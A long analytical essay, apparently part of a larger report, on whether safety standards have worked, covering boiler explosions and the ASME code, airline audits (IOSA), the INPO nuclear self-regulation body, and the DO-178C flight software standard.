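The same company history reports that boilers in the United States exploded about 90 times a year in the 1850s. Western steamboats accounted for about six of those explosions a year after 1852. Nearly all the rest happened in factories, mills and locomotives, which the federal law did not cover. Their owners tended to regard explosions as acts of God and expected to lose a worker or two.

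A discussion group called the Polytechnic Club had the idea of selling boiler insurance and inspecting every boiler they insured. Some of its members later founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB), which opened in 1866. Like the 1838 inspectors, HSB got its income from boiler owners. But unlike those inspectors, who kept their $5 fee even if a steamboat they passed later exploded, HSB had to pay for the damage if it passed a bad boiler.

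The inspections were not always thorough. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* printed one of the company's early monthly reports, in which inspectors examined 332 boilers. They looked inside 84 and tested 18 with water pressure, the test the 1852 act required every year for passenger steamboats.

HSB says its "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for designing, making and maintaining boilers. Even if they did, they did not reduce the number of explosions nationwide for at least two decades. HSB recorded 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. There were 198 in 1887, and *Steam* gave a similar average for the previous ten years.

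Boilers could have become safer even if the total number of explosions stayed level, provided the number in use was growing. By a rough count, Americans had more than 100,000 boilers in 1890, so about one in 500 exploded each year. Without a similar count for the 1860s, we can't tell whether that was an improvement. Comparing insured boilers with uninsured ones would also mislead, because HSB could refuse to insure bad boilers. HSB had no power over owners who did not buy a policy.

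### From Brockton to a national code

In March 1905, the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shut down its two-year-old boiler for maintenance and went back to using an older one. The old boiler exploded at 7:50 a.m. on 20 March. The four-storey building collapsed and caught fire, trapping workers who had survived the blast under timber and machinery, according to the City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018). The New England Historical Society reports that dozens died.

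A five-person Board of Boiler Rules then drafted a short document, which the Massachusetts legislature endorsed. The document set pressure limits, including 25 psi for cast-iron systems, and gave guidelines for plugs and rivets. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional society founded in 1880, assembled the board, according to its own *The True Harnessing of Steam*. But the board's usual name, the Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules, suggests it was a state body.

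State boiler laws made business harder for manufacturers who sold in many states, because each state could require its own design and its own stamp on the metal. Charles Gorton, who chaired a group campaigning for uniform laws, once saw a boiler with twenty-two stamps, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*.

Manufacturers therefore had a commercial reason to want one good standard. Edward Meier, who proposed the ASME code in 1911, was president of both ASME and a boiler company. A past member of the Massachusetts board chaired the committee, and ASME says that boiler makers, users and government agencies all took part. The first edition is dated 1914, and ASME issued it in 1915. Having makers on the committee brought in expertise but also made abuse possible. Decades later, in the Hydrolevel case, a company used an ASME committee to damage a competitor.

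The ASME code became binding as states adopted it, and California added little of its own. The California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* contained seven pages of state orders, followed by the full ASME code and its appendix, which took up 114 pages. The state orders required most boilers to be inspected internally and externally every year. The committee responsible for them included representatives of a boiler works, an insurance company, an engineers' union and a firemen's union. A legislature today would probably only cite the code, but printing it let California's boiler owners read the law without buying a copy from ASME.

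States could still disagree about who was competent to inspect a boiler. In December 1919 Carl Myers, Ohio's chief boiler inspector, and six other chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. In 1921 Myers described the board as the enforcement body of ASME's code committee, with the aim of "one code, one inspector, and one stamp".

The National Board commissions inspectors who pass its exam, but they work for states, insurance companies or independent firms. Boiler Connection's *What the National Board Is*, a trade guide, says that every boiler built in the United States with an ASME stamp gets a National Board number, under which the Board keeps a permanent record of its design, construction and inspection. An inspector in one state can therefore look up a boiler that a colleague approved in another. An insurance company's inspector can hold the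 same commission as a state's, so the system gave inspections legal force while keeping the insurer's incentive to inspect carefully.

### Better steel, welding and electric power

Boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States in 1905, according to Leveson. ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports* gives 127 deaths from accidents with boilers and other pressure vessels in all of North America in the ten years to about 2001, or just under 13 a year. Annual deaths therefore fell by about 97%, but two figures nearly a century apart are not enough to tell when the fall happened or how much of it the code caused.

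Better materials could also explain the decline in explosions. Nineteenth-century makers riveted boilers together from iron plates of uneven quality, while later makers had stronger steel and could weld the joints. Another possible explanation is the water-tube boiler, which heats water in many narrow tubes instead of one large shell, so any part that bursts holds less water. An 1880 article describes one in a Brooklyn sugar refinery that failed through gross carelessness without a disastrous explosion, though the article was reprinted in *Steam*, a handbook whose publisher sold boilers of this type.

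Engineers also learned from accidents. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022) attributes the early explosions to makers building high-pressure boilers before anyone properly understood them, and says that for decades progress came largely through trial and error.

The effects of better materials and knowledge are hard to separate from the effect of the code, because a code is one way they reach makers who would otherwise ignore them. The 1852 act required stamped iron, and the Massachusetts rules prohibited cast iron at high pressures. Some makers would have bought better steel anyway, so the code mattered most for the rest.

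Electric power could also have reduced deaths without making boilers safer. A factory that runs its machines on electricity from a power station no longer needs a steam engine, so fewer people work beside a boiler. Measuring how much of the fall in deaths came from this would require the number of explosions per boiler, but the national death totals don't include the number of boilers.

Britain provides the best evidence that technology was not the whole explanation. In 1905, boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States, although engineers in both countries had access to much the same steel and electrical equipment. The United States had about twice as many people, so boiler numbers alone would explain the gap only if it had roughly 14 times as many boilers per person. Leveson attributes the gap to the high standards Britain had enforced since the late nineteenth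 century.

It is less clear who did the enforcing. *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Bartrip, 1980) quotes a witness who told a parliamentary committee in 1870 that he could not understand why factory boilers were "left without any inspection whatever". But a private association in Manchester had been promoting inspections since 1855, and insurers joined in a few years later. Britain's record therefore supports inspection in general more strongly than inspection by the state.

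Evidence from within the United States is weaker. Massachusetts already had its rules in force when a boiler at an ice company near Pittsfield exploded in December 1910 and killed 17 people (US Deadly Events, *1910 — Dec 29, Boiler explosion, Morewood Lake Ice Company*). The explosion shows that the rules left some dangerous boilers in use, though one explosion doesn't show that they failed. The National Board argues that inspections prevent accidents because inspectors find far more violations than there are accidents. But violations would outnumber accidents even if inspections prevented none, since most violations would never have led to an explosion.

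A better test would compare states that adopted the code early with states that adopted it late. South Carolina, for example, had no boiler law until 2005, according to the National Board. But the comparison would probably understate the code's effect, because manufacturers that already built to the ASME code for other states had little reason to make worse boilers for South Carolina.

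## Why do airlines and nuclear plants follow their safety standards?

Airlines and nuclear plants face much tighter legal control than South Carolina's boilers did. In most countries, an airline can't carry a paying passenger until a regulator has approved both the aircraft and the company that flies it, and nuclear plants need a licence to run. But airlines and nuclear plant owners also submit to demanding inspections that their own industries set up and that the law mostly doesn't require.

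### How an aviation accident leads to new rules

A new type of aircraft can't carry passengers until it passes design certification, in which its manufacturer shows the regulator, through analysis, ground tests and test flights, that the design meets the airworthiness standards. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), authorises some engineers in private industry to approve parts of a design on its behalf. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied how other dangerous industries manage risk, explains that regulators rely on industry in this way because few people have the expertise and the government often can't match what companies pay them. The drawback is that such an engineer may work for the company whose design he is checking, which became a scandal after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

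An airline needs a separate approval, its operating certificate. To get one, it has to show that it can train crews, maintain its aircraft and manage its flights. The regulator can later suspend the certificate, which grounds the airline.

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. The NTSB doesn't write aviation rules or certify aircraft or airlines, so it can blame the FAA without blaming itself. It publishes what it thinks caused the crash and recommends changes, and the FAA decides whether to adopt them. A new rule applies to the next design submitted for certification, or to every airline that wants to keep its operating certificate.

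The rule that comes out of this process may not address the cause of the accident. In February 2009 a plane flown by Colgan Air, a regional airline, crashed near Buffalo, New York, and killed 50 people. Congress responded with a law under which most new airline co-pilots need 1,500 hours of flying experience, up from 250. Both pilots on the Colgan flight already had more than 1,500 hours, so this requirement would not have prevented the crash, though the law may have prevented others.

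Crashes are now too rare to be the only source of lessons. Aviation staff can also report mistakes and near misses to a confidential database, as the World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) describes. European Union law makes some reports compulsory, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). A pilot who nearly landed on the wrong runway has good reason to keep quiet if reporting it could get her fired, so confidentiality brings in information that investigators would otherwise never get. The reports don't show how common such mistakes are, because nobody knows what share of them people report. A rise in reports could mean that staff are making more mistakes or that they are reporting more of the ones they make.

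American airlines also share safety data with each other. According to *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, they agreed not to compete on safety, and in 1997 the industry and the government formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to look for hazards together.

This works only if accident investigations are finished. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, the country where the accident happened is responsible for completing the investigation. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), a trade body whose members carry most of the world's air traffic, found that countries had completed only 63% of the reports for investigations from 2019 to 2023 as the rules require (IATA, 2026). The share was 78% in North America and 19% in Africa, which also had the highest accident rate of any region in 2025.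 Under-funded aviation authorities could explain both Africa's low completion rate and its high accident rate.

The United States puts pressure on countries whose regulators are weak. The FAA has no direct authority over a foreign airline's home regulator, but it can judge whether that regulator meets ICAO's standards. Rosenkrans (2011), in *Delving into IOSA*, reports that 22 of the 102 countries the FAA had assessed did not meet them. Airlines from those countries could not start flying to the United States. If a country lost its good rating, its airlines that already flew to the United States could not change their operations, and American airlines had to stop selling seats on their flights. John Barbagallo, the FAA manager in charge, said the programme had brought more than 100 countries into compliance. That seems inconsistent with his own figures, since only 80 countries were in compliance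 at the time and some of them had presumably always complied. He was more convincing when he said that countries cooperate because they and their airlines could lose a lot of money.

### How much safer has flying become?

In 1959, at the start of the jet age, jet airliners had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, which uses Boeing's data. By 1969 the rate was below 5. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the rate fell a further 60% between the decade to 2015 and the decade to 2025. Human Progress' *Global airline safety improved as accident rates fell in 2025* quotes ICAO's rate for 2025 as 0.11.

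| Period | Fatal accidents per million flights | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | more than 35 | Boeing data, from Flight Safety Foundation |
| 1969 | less than 5 | Boeing data, from Flight Safety Foundation |
| 1959–2025 | 0.65 | Boeing |
| 2012–16 | 0.29 | IATA |
| 2021–25 | 0.18 | IATA |
| 2025 | 0.21 | IATA |
| 2025 | 0.11 | ICAO, from Human Progress |

The rates for 2025 differ because the organisations count different things. IATA counted eight fatal accidents, half of them involving turboprops (propeller aircraft with turbine engines). ICAO counted four. Boeing, which leaves out turboprops, small jets and aircraft built in Russia or China, listed three. Boeing also left out the deadliest crash of the year, Air India 171, which killed 241 people on board, because an ICAO study group had not yet decided what type of accident it was. With so few accidents, one such decision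 changes the rate a lot, so averages over five or ten years are a better guide.

The fall since 1959 is too large to be explained by how crashes were counted, but it's harder to say how much of it the standards caused. The steepest part came in the 1960s, when pilots and engineers were still learning how the new jets behaved. There were also few jet flights in 1959, so a handful of crashes produced a very high rate.

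Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* attributes much of the improvement in safety to new generations of aircraft. Boeing's figures for the 737 fit this. For the first models, the rate of accidents that both destroyed the aircraft and killed someone was 0.87 per million departures. It fell to 0.27 for the models that followed in the 1980s and 0.08 for those introduced in the late 1990s, then rose to 0.27 for the 737 MAX. Part of the improvement came from better air traffic control and pilot training in the decades when the newer models flew.

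As with boiler steel, technology and standards are hard to separate here. Since the 1970s, for example, the FAA has required large airliners to carry equipment that warns the crew when they are about to fly into the ground. An engineer invented the equipment, but some airlines would not have bought it without the rule.

### The airlines' own audit

Airlines often sell seats under their own name on flights that another airline operates, which is called code-sharing. Each airline used to send its own auditors to check that each of its partners was safe. In September 2003 IATA launched the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), a single audit whose results all the partners could use. IATA says this has saved the industry over 6,400 duplicate audits, so airlines had a reason to want IOSA whether or not it improved safety.

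The audit covers how an airline manages flying, maintenance and other operations. Most of its requirements come from ICAO's standards and from American and European regulations. It now has 916 requirements, according to IATA's fact sheet (2026). Rosenkrans describes how the audit worked in 2011. The airline chose one of eight commercial audit firms, and the same firm could visit beforehand as a consultant to help it prepare. The auditors recorded a "finding" for every standard the airline did not meet. Some airlines had none and at least one had more than 400. If the airline corrected them all within 12 months, IATA listed it on a public registry for 24 months from the audit.

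An airline that misses the deadline never appears on IATA's registry, or drops off it when its registration expires. IATA doesn't publish a list of airlines that fail. An unregistered airline can still fly, because its government issues its operating certificate. But it can't be a member of IATA, which has required registration since 2006, or join any of the three global airline alliances, according to IATA (2023). It may also lose code-share partners. United Airlines, for example, requires registration from every partner that flies in United's colours. Regulators in China, the European Union and the United States use IOSA when they decide whether to allow a code-share with a foreign airline.

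In 2011, airlines picked their own auditors, a weakness common in certification. IATA now recruits auditors into its own pool, which should make them less dependent on pleasing the airline. However, IATA's consulting arm sells airlines help preparing for the audit, so IATA earns money from both.

Some evidence suggests that the older audits missed a lot. In 2022 IATA began focusing each audit on the areas where that airline faced the most risk. The 229 audits of this kind in 2025 found, on average, twice as many failures to meet the standards as conventional audits did, although they checked fewer standards.

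Colgan Air was on the IOSA registry when one of its planes crashed. Its IOSA audit had found that the airline's system for checking its own work was ineffective, and Colgan completed a plan to fix the problems in September 2007. The NTSB's chair, Deborah Hersman, said that a better system might have caught problems with pilots' training records. The FAA inspector responsible for Colgan knew about the audit but had no copy of the report and thought the findings were minor. IOSA reports belong to the audited airline, and the FAA had given its inspectors no guidance on using them.

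### Do safer airlines simply join?

In 2025, airlines on the IOSA registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. IATA reports a gap of nearly three to one since 2005, which is too persistent to be luck. In its fact sheet, IATA concludes that this "demonstrates that the implementation of global standards improves safety".

The conclusion doesn't follow, because airlines choose whether to apply. Nick Lacey, an executive at one of the audit firms, said in 2010 that his firm had made many preparatory visits to airlines that never came back for the audit. Those were probably the airlines furthest from passing. Registered and unregistered airlines may also differ in what they fly and where. Worldwide, turboprops had about four times as many accidents per flight as jets in 2025, and African airlines had six times as many as European ones.

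IATA's figures also give some reason to doubt that the audit is the main difference between the groups. Airlines had 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. The published rates imply that registered airlines had 30 of those accidents in about 30.5 million flights, and unregistered airlines had 21 in about 8.2 million. IATA's members, nearly all of which are registered, had 0.72 accidents per million flights, or 21 in about 29 million. That leaves nine accidents in roughly 1.5 million flights, or about six per million, for registered airlines that aren't members. These airlines had passed the same audit as the members, but their accident rate was more than twice that of unregistered airlines. Nine accidents in one year could be bad luck, but it would be odd if the audit were what made the members so safe.

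A difference-in-differences study of airlines that registered at different times would be a better test. Accidents are so rare that the study might need to count near misses instead. Airlines would also have made many of the changes while preparing for the audit, so the comparison should start from when they applied.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) take a more favourable view in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They studied voluntary schemes in aviation and nuclear power, using incident statistics, case histories and expert assessments, and concluded that industry groups had been key to improving safety in both. That could be true of aviation even if IOSA's accident figures aren't enough to establish it. Some airlines have corrected hundreds of failings to get on the registry, and I would be surprised if none of those corrections had prevented an accident. From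 the numbers, I think IOSA probably helps, but by much less than a factor of three.

### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within weeks, executives at other electricity companies decided they "had best establish a mechanism to help each other focus on safety", as one later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. A presidential commission then recommended that the industry set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to strict standards from the regulator. In December 1979 the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

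Nuclear companies supported INPO out of self-interest, because people frightened by an accident at one reactor tend to want all reactors closed, however well the others are run. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes the companies' support to their recognition that what any one of them does affects them all. Rees named his book *Hostages of Each Other* after this predicament. He describes the result as a surprising success for self-regulation, which he calls "communitarian" because it relied on the companies' sense of belonging to one industry with shared obligations.

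The oil spill commission describes INPO's inspections as they stood around 2010, when 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying plant data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing and reviewing the report. It watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, training and how the plant dealt with its own mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want managers to think that ticking every box made a plant safe.

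Visiting inspectors spread knowledge in both directions. An engineer from a plant in Georgia might notice a problem at an Ohio plant that the staff there had stopped seeing, and might also take a good idea home. INPO posted useful lessons on a private website after removing the plant's name.

INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. About 40% of plants had a 1, 40% to 50% had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot to people whose own businesses would suffer if his plant had an accident. A 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s.

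INPO had other ways to put pressure on a company. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, INPO could take a problem to the company's board, which had led to changes of executives, and a plant's rating affected its insurance premiums. Some members resisted during INPO's first five years, and the industry responded by giving INPO more authority.

Insurance also gave companies a financial stake in one another's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as Congress later amended it, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute. But the Act also caps the industry's total liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) puts the cap at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Owners don't pay for harm beyond the cap, so they have less financial reason to prevent the worst accidents than to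 prevent moderately bad ones.

### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant is the best-known case of INPO's methods failing to fix a bad plant quickly. In December 1984 INPO evaluators found "clear evidence of declining performance" and described the problems as longstanding, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. In 1985 an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls.

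The plant kept running until 31 March 1987, when the NRC ordered it to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the board a scathing assessment of the company's senior managers, and the president and chairman left in 1988. The plant did not restart until 1989.

INPO's inspectors identified the decline more than two years before the NRC closed the plant, but their private criticism was not enough to make the directors replace the managers. The directors did that only once the NRC had closed the plant and the company was losing money every day. By the time the oil spill commission described INPO, the institute met the NRC four times a year and notified the regulator of serious problems at particular plants, so a chief executive who ignored INPO could expect to hear from the NRC.

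The same industry has behaved differently where no regulator oversaw it. Electricity companies that burn coal produce toxic ash. When political opposition blocked federal and state rules on storing it, the companies adopted a voluntary plan, and the US Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water across the surrounding county. The dam's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also runs nuclear plants and is a member of INPO. This case doesn't prove that regulation would have prevented the spill. Coal companies also had less to fear from one another's accidents, since nobody expected a burst ash pond to close every coal plant in the country. The oil spill commission concluded from cases like this that self-policing can supplement a government regulator but can't replace one.

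### Did INPO make the plants safer?

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. In 1980 they produced a little under 60% of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year. Since the early 2000s the figure has been around 90%. Unplanned shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year to fewer than one. These shutdowns are a useful safety indicator because each one means that something went wrong and that the reactor had to rely on its safety systems.

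INPO accounts for only part of this improvement. The NRC tightened its own requirements after Three Mile Island, including those for operator training, and it could close a plant that did not meet them. Then in the 1990s several states opened their electricity markets to competition. Companies that had been able to pass their costs on to customers now lost money whenever a reactor was idle. Companies with good records bought reactors from companies that had only one or two. Some of the worst plants closed permanently, which raised the industry average without improving any plant.

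The timing helps a little in separating the possible causes. Much of the fall in unplanned shutdowns came in the 1980s, before competition, so INPO and the NRC are more likely explanations for it. Most of the rise in output came in the 1990s, when the economic pressure was strongest. It is harder to separate INPO's effect from the NRC's, because every American reactor answered to both at the same time.

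A researcher could still learn something by checking whether plants improved faster after a bad INPO grade than similar plants that had narrowly avoided one. Outsiders can't do this because they can't see the grades, but INPO has the data. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), it collects figures on everything from single components to a plant's monthly output, and companies use them to compare their reactors with the rest of the industry.

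### The costs of secrecy and of strict rules

INPO's defenders reasonably argue that managers speak more freely to inspectors when their answers won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and that confidentiality lets a chief executive admit a bad grade to his peers without damaging the company's share price. The disadvantage is that people who live near a plant with a grade of 4 have no way of finding out its grade.

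Secrecy matters less if the public regulator is strict, but critics have doubted that the NRC was. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by the advocacy group POGO, takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure. It also quotes a commissioner who cited the NRC's own estimate, in 1985, of about a 50–50 chance of another severe accident within twenty years. No such accident happened in the United States in that time, but one accident-free period is weak evidence about whether the estimate was right.

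There was at least one close call, in 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The damage had built up for years while both INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant. A second inspector adds less protection than it appears to when it relies on the same managers for information as the first.

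Critics on the other side argue that nuclear regulation has been so strict that it made new plants too expensive to build. If companies burn coal instead, the regulation could cause more deaths than it prevents, even if every rule made reactors safer, because air pollution from coal plants kills people every year without any accident.

The complaint is mainly about the NRC, since INPO deals with how companies run their plants. After Three Mile Island, the NRC changed its requirements while many reactors were under construction. Builders had to redo finished work and pay interest on their loans during the delays. But the industry was already in trouble. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and the accident, partly because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected and interest rates were high. Rules had also been tightening before 1979,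 so regulation could still deserve a good part of the blame.

American companies also made their plants harder to approve by using many different designs. France built large numbers of nearly identical reactors, so its engineers and regulators could reuse much of their work. Some of the cost that critics attribute to strict safety standards may therefore have come from applying them to a new design each time.

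## Have standards for flight software worked?

French regulators could reuse much of their work on one reactor when they approved the next, but aviation regulators can reuse less of their work on software. The FAA approves a program only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, because systems that work well separately can interfere with each other in unexpected ways, as Rushby explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011).

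Manufacturers normally follow a standard called DO-178C to show that flight software is fit to fly. RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards, issued the original DO-178 in 1982. The 1992 version, DO-178B, lasted almost twenty years. DO-178C replaced it in 2011 with few changes to the core text, so most evidence about DO-178B also applies to DO-178C. The FAA accepts the standard as one way to meet its regulations, and manufacturers may propose another.

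### From a possible failure to a tested program

The manufacturer first works out what would happen if each function on the aircraft failed. A function can fail by stopping or by doing the wrong thing, which is often more dangerous. The worst failures, called catastrophic, leave the aircraft unable to fly and land safely. Under FAA guidance, a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one across the lifetimes of all aircraft of that type. Engineers usually translate this into a rate of about one failure per billion flight-hours.

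Rushby gives one explanation for the target of one failure per billion hours for each kind of catastrophic failure. Suppose 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has 10 systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in 10 ways, there are 100 ways to lose an aircraft. To keep expected losses to about one, each kind of failure can happen only once in a billion hours. But some aircraft types now have fleets of thousands. On the same assumptions, a fleet of 1,000 would suffer about ten catastrophes if every system only just met the target.

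The software then gets a level, based on the worst failure it could cause or contribute to. Each level has its own number of objectives, which Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) give in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target rate per flight-hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft can't continue to fly and land safely | 1 in a billion | 71 |
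| B | Hazardous: safety margins shrink a lot, or the crew may be unable to cope | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major: the crew has less control or more work | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor: safety margins shrink slightly | – | 26 |
| E | None | – | none |

DO-178C falls between a prescriptive standard and a performance standard. Its objectives specify what developers must check and document, and developers can usually choose how to do so. But most objectives concern how developers build the software, not how the finished program behaves in flight.

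Developers write down what the program should do, break this into detailed requirements, and then write the code. They must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. This tracing reveals missing features, as well as code that matches no requirement and may do something nobody planned for.

The developers base their tests on the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests exercised, which is called structural coverage. At Level A, the tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program raises the spoilers, the wing panels that help an aircraft stop, only if both the left and right wheels are carrying weight. Three tests are enough: weight on both sides, on the left only, and on the right only. A decision with ten conditions may need as few as 11 tests, compared with 1,024 to try every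 combination.

Coverage also reveals problems other than bad tests. If tests based on the requirements never reach some part of the code, either the requirements are not detailed enough or the code has no purpose. Rushby worries that, because the standard doesn't explain what each objective is for, a company might replace this kind of testing with a newer method that is just as thorough but misses these problems.

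For some objectives, someone independent of the development team must do the checking. Company engineers approved by the FAA also review the work at set stages, as they do for other parts of an aircraft. Rushby argues that these engineers may know the software better than an outsider could.

### A very good record, with several explanations

*The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) reported that no passenger jet had been lost to a software failure in the 22 years since the standard came out, although more than 22,000 certified jets were in service. Daniels, an engineer at a software verification company, found this "comforting and surprising". When the fleet had grown to 27,000, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) made the narrower claim that no passenger aircraft had been lost because software built to the standard failed to meet its requirements.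 The narrower claim excludes accidents in which the requirements themselves were dangerous.

The NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway are more doubtful, writing in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether such standards work "(or even what that means)". A standard might, for example, prevent particular mistakes or keep incompetent companies out of the business. It might also work mainly by letting certifiers refuse a program they distrust, in which case their skill would matter much more than the text of the standard.

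The record could also be good for reasons unrelated to the standard. Several people at a workshop that Graydon and Holloway organised thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without a standard. Rushby points out that few companies make aircraft systems, most have long experience, and Boeing and Airbus supervise their suppliers closely. He worried that companies were outsourcing software to firms without that experience. Pilots also prevent some accidents. When a unit that supplies flight data failed on a Boeing 777, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally.

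If the objectives make software safer, programs that meet more of them should have fewer defects. Daniels cites an analysis of software for the C-130J military transport aircraft, which found no significant difference between Levels A and B. But Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, so the analysis had little chance of finding a difference. Comparing Levels C and D, which are 36 objectives apart, would be more informative, but companies don't publish the data researchers would need.

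The kinds of errors that cause incidents are better evidence for the standard than the number of crashes. Rushby reports that essentially all flight software failures come from bad requirements and none from programming errors. Daniels (2018), in a mailing list message titled *A small taste of what we're up against*, likewise attributes most of the incidents he had collected to requirements. In 1993, for example, an Airbus A320 overran a runway in Warsaw partly because its software would not raise the spoilers until both main landing gear legs registered weight. The software did what its requirements specified, and it would have passed the three tests described above.

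DO-178C concentrates on whether code meets its requirements. If that work achieved little, we would expect programming errors to appear in incident reports more often than they do. This evidence isn't conclusive, because bad requirements may cause more trouble than bad code in other industries too, and companies keep many minor failures private. But it suggests that the aviation industry is good at making code meet its requirements.

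### Three billion hours

Testing a program for long enough might seem a simpler way to find out whether it is safe. Suppose the program fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). After n failure-free hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ that would have given such a clean run only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n

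After 10,000 hours without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence only that the program fails less often than about once in 3,300 hours. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion hours at the same confidence would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single system running day and night. Daniels and Tudor reproduce a table from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, that gives the same 3 billion hours for 95% confidence and 4.6 billion for 99%.

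A fleet can build up hours faster. If all 27,000 jets ran the same program and each flew 3,000 hours a year, they would need about 37 years. But any change to the program during that time would restart the count unless the manufacturer could show that the change made no difference. The jets would also be carrying passengers throughout the test.

Daniels and Tudor argue that even this calculation is too optimistic, because software doesn't fail at a constant rate. They describe a program that can't handle 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it will have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020. The formula would put its failure rate below about one in 11,700 hours, but the program would fail the next day. Running a million copies for an hour each would not reveal the fault either, unless that hour fell on 29 February.

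DO-178C states that a software level does not imply any failure rate. This leaves a gap in the argument for approving an aircraft, because the regulator wants catastrophic failures to be rarer than one per billion hours, while the standard provides evidence that the code is correct. Rushby suspected that the overall failure rate of recent software was closer to one per 10 million hours, or worse, because several incidents had involved software that had flown for far less than a billion hours. Those failures did not cause crashes, so his estimate doesn't show that the software missed the target for catastrophic failures.

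### What researchers proposed in 2014

Graydon and Holloway's workshop, held in Newcastle upon Tyne in May 2014, was about how to find out whether such standards work. Rushby and colleagues offered a way to close the gap between correct code and a low failure rate. They suggested that all the checking gives certifiers confidence that the software has no dangerous faults at all. If p is the probability that it has none, and q is the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight, then:

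probability of no failure in n flights = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second part shrinks towards zero as the number of flights grows, but the first part stays the same. If p is 0.99, the chance of completing any number of flights without a failure is at least 99%. By contrast, a program known to fail once in a million flights is almost certain to fail within 100 million. Confidence that a program has no faults can therefore support a prediction about a fleet's whole lifetime, which no practical amount of testing could do.

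Certifiers also want some protection in case the program has a fault. Rushby and colleagues calculated that if p is above 0.9, a failure-free record gives useful extra confidence about up to ten times as many flights in total, even on the most pessimistic assumptions about q. About 1,000 failure-free test flights would therefore cover the first 10,000 flights. If those were also free of failures, they would cover the first 100,000, and five such steps would reach 100 million. The Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights by the time of the calculation.

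Rushby and colleagues think this explains how certification already works in practice. It also means the first passengers on a new aircraft provide some of the evidence that the aircraft is safe for later passengers.

Finding p is the difficult part. Rushby and colleagues suggested asking certifiers to imagine 100 programs that met a group of objectives and estimate how many would ever fail because of the kind of flaw those objectives target. They also suggested counting programs that had been in use for years without such a failure. But certifiers' answers would be opinions, and the programs with the longest records are the oldest, so they may be simpler than new ones.

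Other proposals would test the standard more directly. Daniels wanted one team to check an existing open-source program to Level D, while another checked it to Level C and then did the extra work for B and A. Researchers could then compare the defects found with the effort spent at each level. In *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, McDermid (2014) proposed asking experts whether the higher levels of a standard reduce uncertainty more than the lower ones. Asking experts would cost much less than Daniels's experiment and could show whether a larger study was worthwhile. McDermid guessed that a European railway software standard would fail this test.

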